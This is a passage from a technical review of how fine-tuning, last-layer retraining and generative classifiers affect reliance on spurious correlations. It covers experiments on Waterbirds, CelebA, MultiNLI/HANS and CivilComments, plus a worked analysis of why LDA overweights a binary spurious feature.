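A single network often goes through both kinds of training. Developers take a network already trained on a large collection of data, add a new final layer, or *head*, that turns its features into label scores, and train on a smaller labelled set. They can freeze the network and train only the head, which amounts to using a linear probe as the classifier, or let the label loss adjust every weight, which is called full *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on data like the labelled examples, but that accuracy does not measure how the features from the first stage have changed.

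### How a new head moves old features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked this out for a linear model. The pretrained network turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, and the head $v$ turns those into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. When gradient descent on the squared error adjusts $B$, one small step changes the features of any input $u$ by

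$$\Delta(Bu)\;\propto\; v\sum_i \big(y_i-v^\top Bx_i\big)\,\big(x_i^\top u\big),$$

where the sum runs over the training examples. The first bracket is the error on example $i$, and the second measures what that example has in common with $u$. A head with random weights makes large errors at first, so the features of training-like inputs move a lot. If $u$ has nothing in common with any training input, its features do not move at all. The head changes too, and the same head has to serve both kinds of input.

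Suppose an animal's coat $x_1$ and horns $x_2$ show how cow-like it is, and the correct score is $x_1+x_2$. The pretrained network supplies a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, which equals the correct score. All the training cattle are hornless, so $x_2=0$. A linear probe learns the weight $v=1$ on this feature, so its predictions are also correct for horned cattle.

Fine-tuning from $v=0$ raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=1$. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so with very small steps $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-1$. Training therefore ends at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$. The predictions for hornless cattle are perfect, but $b_2$ is still 1, so horns count for 0.79 instead of 1. If the head starts at $v=2$, horns end up counting for 1.82.

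Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks when the training data cover only some directions of the input space. Even if the pretrained features are perfect, fine-tuning from a random or zero head leaves some error outside those directions throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. A linear probe on the same features has no such error. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning fits the training distribution better than a linear probe because it can improve the features, which the probe keeps frozen.

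Given this argument, a possible remedy is to fit the head on the frozen network first, then fine-tune the whole network. In the cattle example, fine-tuning then starts with the head at $v=1$, where the training error is already zero, so no weights change. The proof for this procedure covers only perfect features, so whether it works for real ones has to be tested experimentally.

### Fine-tuning against a frozen network

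Kumar and colleagues trained models on six image datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. In one pair, the training pictures of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted test pictures showed brown bears and polar bears.

| Method | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
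| Probe, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The results varied considerably between datasets. Fine-tuning beat the probe on CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% against 82.7%) and ImageNetV2, both designed to reproduce the original datasets closely. The probe had its largest lead on DomainNet, where models trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The probe scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. But the probe also did better on new sketches, so DomainNet does not show a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. Without DomainNet, the probe's average lead under shift falls from 6.9 points to about 5.

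The probe's advantage depended on the quality of the pretrained features, as the theory predicts. When Kumar and colleagues used an older pretrained network on the animal pictures, one that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat the probe under shift, 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning's average accuracy rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe, when they chose its stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, which no real developer could do.

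The direct measurement of distortion gives weaker support. Fine-tuning moved the features of training-like animal pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The training-like features moved farther, as predicted, but the difference was small. Fitting the head first cut both distances to about a twentieth of their original size, which is better evidence that the early errors of an untrained head cause much of the movement.

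Most of the pretrained networks came from CLIP or from MoCo, a contrastive method that uses only pictures. Neither method reconstructs missing parts of a picture, which is how masked autoencoders learn. The linear argument doesn't depend on how the network learned its features, so it should apply to masked autoencoders too, but these experiments didn't test them.

### Retraining only the last layer

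In the cattle example, the fine-tuned feature still responds to horns at full strength. The model fails because the balance between coat and horns is wrong and the head was fitted to that balance. If real networks fail in a similar way, fitting a new head to suitable data should repair much of the failure without changing the features.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* tests this on datasets with a known shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained each network on labels in the ordinary way. They then replaced the head with a new linear one, fitted on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and spurious feature was equally common. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

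Two of the datasets consist of text. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and comments that mention groups such as women or Muslims are more often labeled toxic.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
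|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results are close to those of group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group and requires a group label for every training example. Training the new head requires group labels only for the small balanced set, but someone still has to know what the shortcut is.

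Kirichenko and colleagues also made a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture showed a waterbird on a water background or a landbird on a land background. A network trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When tested on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but it often relied on the background instead when there was one.

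This result is strong evidence against the broad claim that label training destroys concepts. In these networks, the core feature survived training on labels that strongly favored the shortcut. The result does not contradict Kumar and colleagues, because the new head here learns from examples of the combinations on which the old one failed, while the head in the fine-tuning experiments learns only from the original distribution and is then tested on sketches or on bears unlike those in its training data.

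### Where the features came from

The Waterbirds network had already been trained on ImageNet, and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) measured how much that contributed. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that had never seen Waterbirds reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy after a head was fitted on the balanced set. Training the network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that has many of these bird types among its classes, accuracy was 94% without the Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it. The Waterbirds results therefore mostly show that fine-tuning on data with a shortcut leaves existing bird features in place. They provide little evidence about whether a network would learn those features from such data.

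The image networks in these experiments also learned their bird features from labels, since ImageNet training is classification. When Izmailov and colleagues compared ways of pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training on labels gave the best features for a retrained head, and the self-supervised methods SimCLR, DINO and Barlow Twins did almost as well. Pretraining the network at all mattered more than the choice of objective, since a randomly initialised network did poorly on Waterbirds and on satellite images.

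Training methods designed to prevent shortcuts helped mainly by producing a better final layer, rather than better features. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After both networks' final layers were retrained, ordinary training was slightly ahead, 91.1% to 90%. Across all the datasets, none of the methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining.

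Last-layer retraining helps less on other problems. On satellite images, where the worst group is the region of the world with the lowest accuracy, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 41.6%. Part of that gain may come from the balanced set's more recent pictures, which resemble the test pictures. On chest X-rays, networks detect a collapsed lung partly by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Retraining the last layer raised the worst-group AUC only from 0.688 to 0.716. The data contain no healthy patients with a drain, so nobody can build a balanced set from them.

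A network can also lack the core feature, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with strings of zeros and ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit in small networks trained from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training examples, a new head could classify the harder image almost as well as a network trained only on the harder images. When the digit always matched, a new head still worked well if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

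In a theoretical analysis in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), a two-layer convolutional network learns the spurious feature quickly, while its response to the core feature barely changes from its random initial value. A pretrained network may avoid this problem because its response to the core feature doesn't start out random.

Texture is a milder example. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the head of an ImageNet network on pictures given the textures of paintings, and its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on the same pictures reached 81.4%. The original features contained some usable information about shape, but refitting the head did not make the network rely on shape as much as training from scratch did.

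### Word overlap in language models

Text offers a cleaner case of prediction followed by labels, because language models train on prediction before they train on any specific task. One well-studied shortcut appears in the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another. In MultiNLI, a dataset for this task, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can learn to rely on word overlap. But "The farmer near the cow saw the fox" does not imply "The cow saw the fox". The HANS test set uses examples built from templates to expose this shortcut, and a model that always relies on overlap fails every example in which the second sentence doesn't follow.

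Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. BERT, which learned by masked prediction, scored 62.5% on HANS, while the same architecture without pretraining scored 49.9%. A larger BERT scored 71.4%, and the large version of RoBERTa, which trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

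Pretraining evidently helps, but it does not teach the model that word overlap is an unreliable sign that one sentence follows from another. MultiNLI has 393,000 training examples, and in 727 of them the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of examples in which the second sentence does not follow, starting with those with the highest overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not change accuracy.

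This fits the earlier calculation, in which rare exceptions supply half the gradient on the core feature. A network trained from scratch can memorise those exceptions one by one. A pretrained network may already encode who did what to whom. If so, it can fit the exceptions more easily by using that information, and this solution also carries over to new sentences. If there are no exceptions to fit, the label loss does not favour grammar over word overlap.

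The exceptions also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy stops improving therefore gets a model that relies more on the shortcut. An earlier study that fine-tuned BERT for less time reported only 53.8% accuracy on HANS.

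Pretraining did not help on every test. In a second task, models had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the difficult test pairs used the same words in a different order. BERT scored 36.1% on these pairs, while the version without pretraining scored 40.6%. Large RoBERTa scored 39.5%. Only 247 of the 364,000 training examples were comparable to the difficult pairs, and the sentences in the difficult pairs are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Even when given nearly 12,000 difficult pairs in training, the models only approached 90%, whereas they quickly reached 100% with the same number of HANS examples.

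Part of the damage might come from the new head, as in the linear argument. Keeping the language-modelling format avoids adding one, because the model answers with a word such as "yes" or "no" using the output layer it already has. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) found that models fine-tuned this way on a few examples still adopted the overlap shortcut, which they had relied on much less before fine-tuning. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights reduced the problem on all three of the paper's test sets, which suggests that the pretrained model had something worth preserving.

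Current language models also go through a second stage of training, but its targets are often whole answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares three methods for this stage on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example answers. DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO trains on single answers marked as good or bad.

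In one instruction-following task with a spurious correlation of 90%, mean accuracy was 32.9% with SFT, 37.1% with DPO and 39.9% with KTO. DPO and KTO, which learn from judgments, did better than SFT, so continuing to predict tokens gave no protection here. The advantage varied by model, with KTO leading by 11 points on the smallest but slightly behind SFT on the middle one. The size of the correlation had a modest effect, and DPO's accuracy was 40.1% when the correlation was 10%. On another task, SFT scored zero at both correlation levels, so that task was too hard to show whether SFT relied on shortcuts.

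### Training on both losses at once

If the label loss pulls features away from what the first stage learned, an obvious alternative is to keep the first loss running. Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, compared the usual sequence with joint training on

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{self-supervised}}+L_{\text{label}}.$$

The sum resembles the joint likelihood of input and label, although none of their eight self-supervised losses is $-\log p(x)$. Three of the eight are the masked autoencoder, rotation prediction and colourisation, in which the network restores the colours of a grey picture. The other five compare altered copies of pictures. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with all the labels available. The noise columns give accuracy under two strengths of noise that Munia and colleagues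 call adversarial.

| Self-supervised loss | No noise: sequential / joint | Noise 0.1: sequential / joint | Noise 0.5: sequential / joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourisation | 50.9% / 91.0% | 39.9% / 87.8% | 26.1% / 28.6% |
| Masked autoencoder | 59.2% / 83.4% | 57.2% / 78.6% | 22.9% / 27.1% |
| Rotation | 59.3% / 83.9% | 50.3% / 75.8% | 22.5% / 17.8% |
| SimCLR | 72.7% / 82.5% | 72.0% / 81.7% | 52.7% / 57.7% |
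| BYOL | 68.6% / 84.0% | 67.1% / 83.2% | 39.6% / 54.8% |
| MoCo | 82.1% / 89.4% | 77.9% / 87.1% | 21.6% / 30.7% |
| DINO | 65.4% / 80.8% | 63.2% / 79.9% | 25.0% / 53.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 51.6% / 68.8% | 51.4% / 67.8% | 46.6% / 52.5% |

Joint training looks far better until the noise becomes strong. Its lead then shrinks from 40 points to 2.5 for colourisation and from 24 to 4 for the masked autoencoder, and for rotation, joint training falls nearly 5 points behind. But for DINO, its lead grows to almost 29 points.

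The large leads on clean pictures are hard to interpret because the sequential and joint versions of the experiment differ both in the order of the losses and in whether the network learns from labels at all. In the sequential version, Munia and colleagues froze the network after the first stage and trained only a linear head, so labels adjusted the network's features only in the joint version. The comparison doesn't include a fully fine-tuned network, which would separate the two effects. For object detection, they loaded the pretrained weights into a detector and fine-tuned it. The two approaches then performed about equally, and most methods differed by less than 0.005 on a precision score that runs from 0 to 1.

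Accuracy under strong noise also depended on how many labels the joint network had. With all the labels, joint colourisation scored 28.6% at the higher noise level. With a tenth of them it scored 41.5%, although its accuracy on clean pictures was 14 points lower. Joint rotation similarly rose from 17.8% to 34.0%. The label loss may have pushed these networks towards features that work well on clean pictures but poorly under heavy noise, though this is uncertain because each condition used only one random seed.

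The ranking changed again when the test images came from a different source. Munia and colleagues trained networks to pick out informative pictures of disasters on social media and tested them on a separate collection. With a tenth of the labels, the frozen SimCLR network scored 80.4% on the new collection and the joint one 67.7%. With all the labels, colourisation did about equally well either way, at 54.1% and 54.6%. As in Kumar and colleagues' result, SimCLR's good features transferred better when the label loss had not changed them. Colourisation's features were much weaker, so freezing them preserved less of value.

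## Classifying with a model of the inputs

In nearly all the two-stage experiments, a layer trained on labels made the final decision, even when the features below it were learned through prediction. A generative classifier has no such layer and instead chooses the class that makes the whole picture most probable. Li and colleagues argue that such classifiers avoid shortcuts because grass alone does not account for a whole picture of a cow. However, two other groups have built generative classifiers that relied on shortcuts at least as heavily as label-trained classifiers did.

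### One scoring run per class

For images, Li and colleagues use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a training picture $x$ with its label $y$.
2. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$, and mix the noise into the picture.
3. Give the network the noisy picture and the label, and have it predict the noise.
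4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

The noisy picture is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. To classify a new picture, they use the same error as a score:

1. Draw 100 samples of noise and make a noisy copy of the picture with each.
2. Tell the network that the label is "cow", have it predict the noise in every copy, and average the squared errors.
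3. Repeat this with the same noise for "camel" and any other label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

For a cow on sand, the label "cow" helps the network restore the muzzle and ears, while "camel" may help it restore the sand. The average error measures which label helps more over the whole picture. It stands in for the likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid y)\approx-\,\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2+\text{constant}.$$

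The error needs a minus sign because a larger error means a less probable picture. Li and colleagues' equation omits the sign, but their procedure correctly picks the class with the lowest error. The formula is approximate because diffusion training weights the noise levels differently from the exact bound on the likelihood.

For text, Li and colleagues put a class token before the document, as described earlier, and run a next-token model once per class. The class with the highest total log-probability wins:

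$$\log p_\theta(x\mid y)=\sum_i\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i},y).$$

This sum is the model's exact log-likelihood, unlike the diffusion score. The diffusion version needs 200 passes for two classes, while a network trained on labels needs one. Li and colleagues say the diffusion version takes too much computation to be practical.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reduces the computation needed by using an image generator that works at several scales, so the classifier can discard unlikely classes before scoring the whole image. Because the generator models each class separately, it can also learn new classes without retraining on old examples, whereas classifiers trained on labels tend to become less accurate on earlier classes.

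### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared these classifiers with label-trained ones on FMoW and four datasets already discussed, Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and CivilComments. FMoW consists of satellite images. Its test images come from a different period than its training images, and accuracy is measured on the region where the classifier does worst. "Standard" in the table means minimising the average label loss. The "best label-trained" column also includes three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

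| Dataset | Standard, ordinary data | Generative, ordinary data | Standard, under shift | Best label-trained, under shift | Generative, under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

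"Under shift" means accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the others. The generative classifier scored highest under shift on all five datasets, although on CelebA it beat a method that samples both classes equally by only half a point. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher than with standard training, but its average accuracy was almost 11 points lower.

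The generative classifiers showed effective robustness, meaning they did better under shift than their ordinary accuracy predicts, on only some datasets. On CelebA and CivilComments, they scored above the line that relates ordinary accuracy to performance under shift for label-trained classifiers. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they followed that line, so they did better under shift by about as much as their higher ordinary accuracy predicts. They may also have shown effective robustness on Camelyon17, but the results there were noisy.

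All these classifiers, generative and label-trained, started from random weights, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves the label-trained classifiers weak by ordinary standards. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier's 79.4% is a large gain for a network without pretraining, but it is below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by refitting the last layer of a pretrained network. A developer with a pretrained network and a small balanced dataset can therefore do better by refitting the last layer. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CelebA. Pretraining helped, but the network did not match the generative classifier's effective robustness.

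"From scratch" also needs a qualification, because the diffusion models work on compressed versions of the pictures, produced by a separate encoder that other researchers had already trained. When Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy under shift rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon17, and the linear version also did better on CelebA. But worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, which reduced the generative classifier's lead over standard training on that dataset from about 47 points to 30.

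### What the label in the condition adds

Li and colleagues base their explanation on gradient starvation, which they expect generative training to avoid because the model always has more to learn about the inputs. On CivilComments, they tracked the size of the gradient from each example, treating toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the label-trained network, the majority's gradient soon vanished, while the minority's started high and then decayed. In the generative network, the two groups' gradients stayed similar and rose slightly during training.

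This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Most words in a comment have little to do with whether it is toxic, and a model can always make any single comment more probable. A gradient that persists may therefore come mostly from words that don't help with classification.

A better test held the architecture and the number of parameters fixed. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of text model in three ways on CivilComments:

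| What the model learns | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y\mid x)$, the label only | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$, text first and then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| $p(x\mid y)$, label first and then the text | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The second model, which adds $p(x)$, learned to predict every word of the text but relied on the shortcut as much as the first. Learning to predict the input is therefore not enough to explain the generative classifier's advantage. The third model differs in that it predicts the words given the label and uses the probability of the whole text to classify it.

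The number of parameters probably does not explain the image results. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest label-trained network has 26 million, but larger label-trained networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. Enlarging the generative classifier helped on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17, one generative classifier did better at the new hospital than another 5.5 times its size.

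### Shape bias in image generators

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned existing image generators into classifiers without further training. They used the diffusion models Stable Diffusion and Imagen, and Parti, which predicts an image as a sequence of tokens. They wrote a prompt for each class, "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name, and assigned each image to the class whose prompt made the image most probable.

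On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, compared with an average of 96% for people and 21% for a standard ResNet-50. Of the models compared, Imagen also made mistakes that agreed most with people's across 17 sets of altered pictures.

Despite their strong preference for shape, the generators were not the most accurate classifiers of the altered pictures in these sets. Imagen scored 71%, the same as CLIP with 80 prompts, while a very large label-trained network scored 80%. The generators did poorly on rotated pictures, which they also struggled to generate on request.

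The shape bias may come more from training with noise than from modelling the input. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet labels with diffusion-style noise added to the pictures, and its shape bias rose to 57%. Adding noise to the test pictures too raised the shape bias to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the altered sets from 56% to 43%. Heavy noise destroys fine texture before it destroys outlines, so it shifts any network towards shape. But Parti does not use diffusion noise and still had a shape bias of 92%, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

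Shape bias also depends on the prompts. CLIP's was 80% with the same single prompt as the generators and 57% with 80 prompts, so part of the gap between the generators and other models depends on how the researchers extracted the answers. The models also differed in training data, size and resolution, and Jaini and colleagues say that no single factor can account for the differences between them.

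Diffusion classifiers have done less well in other tests. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested an ImageNet-trained one on pictures that were made gradually snowier or more cartoonish. It lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for a label-trained vision transformer and 5 for a masked autoencoder. The gap grew as the changes got stronger. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on more than 30 tasks about how the parts of a scene fit together. They did reasonably well on real pictures but trailed CLIP, especially at counting, and their accuracy depended on how much weight each noise level received in the score.

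### Generative classifiers that used the shortcut

*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) provided evidence against a general advantage before Li and colleagues' study. It used *variational autoencoders*, which are autoencoders with a random code. The researchers first added a label classifier to the code, so that the network learned both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$. On Coloured MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, this network reached 13.2% accuracy, lower than an ordinary classifier's 17.8%. Like Li and colleagues' matched test, this result shows that learning $p(x)$ alongside the label does not prevent a shortcut.

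They also tested a class-conditional model, a generative classifier in Li and colleagues' sense. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with a small blue patch on 90% of the blond training pictures and none of the others.

| Classifier | Patch on blond people | No patches | Patch on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, label-trained | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Class-conditional | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |

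The last column is weak evidence against the class-conditional model, because every person with a patch in the training data was blond, and even an exact model of that data would label a patched picture as blond. The middle column is better evidence. A missing patch favours "not blond" by only ten to one, and hair colour should easily outweigh that, since a classifier trained without patches scored 94.6%. The class-conditional model therefore did much worse than its training data or objective can explain.

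Yang and colleagues' method uses the network's tendency to rely on the shortcut. They split the code into two parts. Both parts feed the reconstruction, but the label loss is applied only to the first, so that part encodes the patch. They then discard the first classifier and train a new one on the second part. This raised accuracy with reversed patches to 87.2%. On chest X-rays, where the machine that took the image indicates the diagnosis, it raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. The method works best when the shortcut takes little information to store. Yang and colleagues expect it to have more trouble with whole backgrounds, such as those in Waterbirds, which contain far more information.

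In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) designed a more direct test. They trained two small networks on artificial data with a core feature, a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time, and a few noise features. One network learned $p(y\mid x)$. The other, a type of network called MADE, learned $p(x\mid y)$ by predicting each feature in turn from the label and the earlier features. The networks had 17,410 and 18,440 parameters respectively. Both had two hidden layers of 128 units and were trained with the same optimiser and stopping rule.

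The label-trained network learned an almost straight boundary that followed the core feature. The generative network learned a distorted boundary and had lower average and worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data. Adding noise features reduced the generative network's accuracy to near chance, while the label-trained network lost little. The ranking was the same for a pair of small transformers.

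The next experiment used film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. A language model rewrote the reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English without changing the verdict. In the most extreme version of the training data, 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. In the test data, style was random. BERT, trained on labels, scored about 27% on its worst combination of verdict and style, and GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, scored close to zero.

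GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was lower than BERT's at every strength of the correlation, even when the styles were evenly split. Style doesn't predict the label in an even split, so that part of the gap must have another cause. But the gap widened steadily as the correlation grew, as one would expect if GPT-2 relied on style more than BERT did. The two models also differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so Kasa, Raavi and colleagues base their causal claim on the artificial data.

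### A bell curve around two values

The artificial data in these studies are simple enough to work out what an ideal generative classifier would do. Li and colleagues used a core feature that follows a bell curve around the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A spurious feature takes only two values. Suppose these are also $+1$ and $-1$, and that the feature equals the label 90% of the time. (They also added about a thousand noise features, which an ideal classifier ignores.)

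Their generative classifier was *linear discriminant analysis*, or LDA. It describes each class by one multi-dimensional bell curve, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance. If the features are independent within a class, the weight on each feature is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class:

$$w_j=\frac{\mu_{j,+}-\mu_{j,-}}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

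The core feature's weight is $2/\sigma^2$. The spurious feature has a mean of $0.9-0.1=0.8$ in the positive class and $-0.8$ in the negative one. Its square is always 1, so its variance within a class is $1-0.8^2=0.36$, and its weight is $1.6/0.36=4.44$.

With $\sigma=0.15$, the core weight is 88.9 and the spurious weight is 5% of that, so an example whose spurious feature has the wrong value is still almost certain to get the right label. In Li and colleagues' simulations, LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, the corresponding label-trained method, needed thousands to do the same. Logistic regression found the widest margin by combining the spurious feature with noise features that happened to fit the few examples where the spurious feature had the wrong value.

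With $\sigma=0.6$, the core weight falls to 5.56, and the spurious weight is 80% of it. Take a minority example with label $+1$ and spurious value $-1$. LDA classifies it correctly only if the core value exceeds 0.8. The core value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-0.8}{0.6}\right)=\Phi(0.33)\approx63\%,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value.

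The exact Bayes rule for these data gives the spurious feature less weight than LDA does. Because the feature is right nine times out of ten, it should shift the log-odds by $\ln 9=2.20$. LDA shifts them by 4.44, which would be correct if the feature were right 85 times for every time it was wrong. With the correct shift, the core value has to exceed only $2.20\times0.36/2=0.40$ to outweigh a wrong spurious feature, and minority accuracy is $\Phi(1.01)\approx84\%$. LDA's accuracy is 21 points lower on the minority but only 1.3 points lower overall (96.2% against 97.5%).

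LDA makes this mistake because a bell curve is a poor description of a feature with two values. A curve with its centre at 0.8 and a variance of 0.36 treats $-1$ as a far more surprising value than it is. The error grows with the correlation. For a feature that is right with probability $\rho$, LDA shifts the log-odds by

$$\frac{2\rho-1}{2\rho(1-\rho)}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

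At $\rho=0.6$ the two are almost equal, 0.42 and 0.41. At $\rho=0.99$ they are 49.5 and 4.6.

Logistic regression avoids this problem because the exact log-odds here are a weighted sum of the two features, so with enough data it can learn the right weights. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that LDA consistently did worse than logistic regression at $\sigma=0.6$, both on ordinary data and on the minority. They conclude that generative classifiers rely more on features that predict the label consistently. At $\sigma=0.15$ the core feature is so consistent that giving the spurious one too much weight does no harm.

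The same misfit may explain part of the conflict between the studies. In Kasa, Raavi and colleagues' data, the spurious feature clusters around two values within each class, but their generative networks describe each feature with a single bell curve, given the label and the earlier features. Because the features are independent within a class, the earlier ones don't help the network predict which cluster the spurious feature will fall in, so its best fit is one wide curve covering both. More data would not remove this error, and their network kept failing as the data grew. If this explanation is right, the experiment compares a label-trained network that can represent the right answer with a generative one that cannot. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither study tested it. Repeating the experiment with a generative network that can place two bell curves on each feature would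 test it.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues chose their networks partly because they thought LDA had an unfair advantage when its assumptions match the data exactly. In Li and colleagues' data, LDA's assumptions match the core feature and the noise but not the spurious feature.

Misfit can't explain everything in the artificial experiments. Pure noise follows a bell curve, so adding noise features should not have reduced a well-fitted generative network to guessing. Making the core feature more reliable should have improved the network's accuracy, as it does for LDA, but the accuracy hardly changed. The network probably also fell short of its best possible fit.

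Text models choose among tokens, so they don't impose a bell curve, but they could make a related error. An exact model of the training data would lower the log-probability of a positive Shakespearean review only once for its style, by the 2.20 that a nine-to-one correlation warrants. A real model has learned from few positive reviews in that style, so it may also give each later Shakespearean word slightly too low a probability. An error of 0.1 per word would add up to 3 over 30 words, which is more than the 2.20 warranted for the style. A classifier that only outputs a label doesn't accumulate errors in this way. This is also speculation, and Waterbirds is evidence against it, because the diffusion classifier did well there even though the background fills most of each picture.

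### Opposite results on the same comments

Li and colleagues' study and the one by Kasa, Raavi and colleagues both use CivilComments, but their results are opposite. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies. The first three columns are models trained from scratch, labeled by number of parameters.

| Model | 3.3 million | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
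| BERT, trained on labels | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Masked prediction of text and label | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The GPT-2 model with the label first is the true generative classifier. The last two models also learn to predict text, but they classify in a single pass by filling in a label token after the text. They did better than BERT, except for the smallest versions and the pretrained GPT-2. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers are vulnerable because they have to score the whole input under each label.

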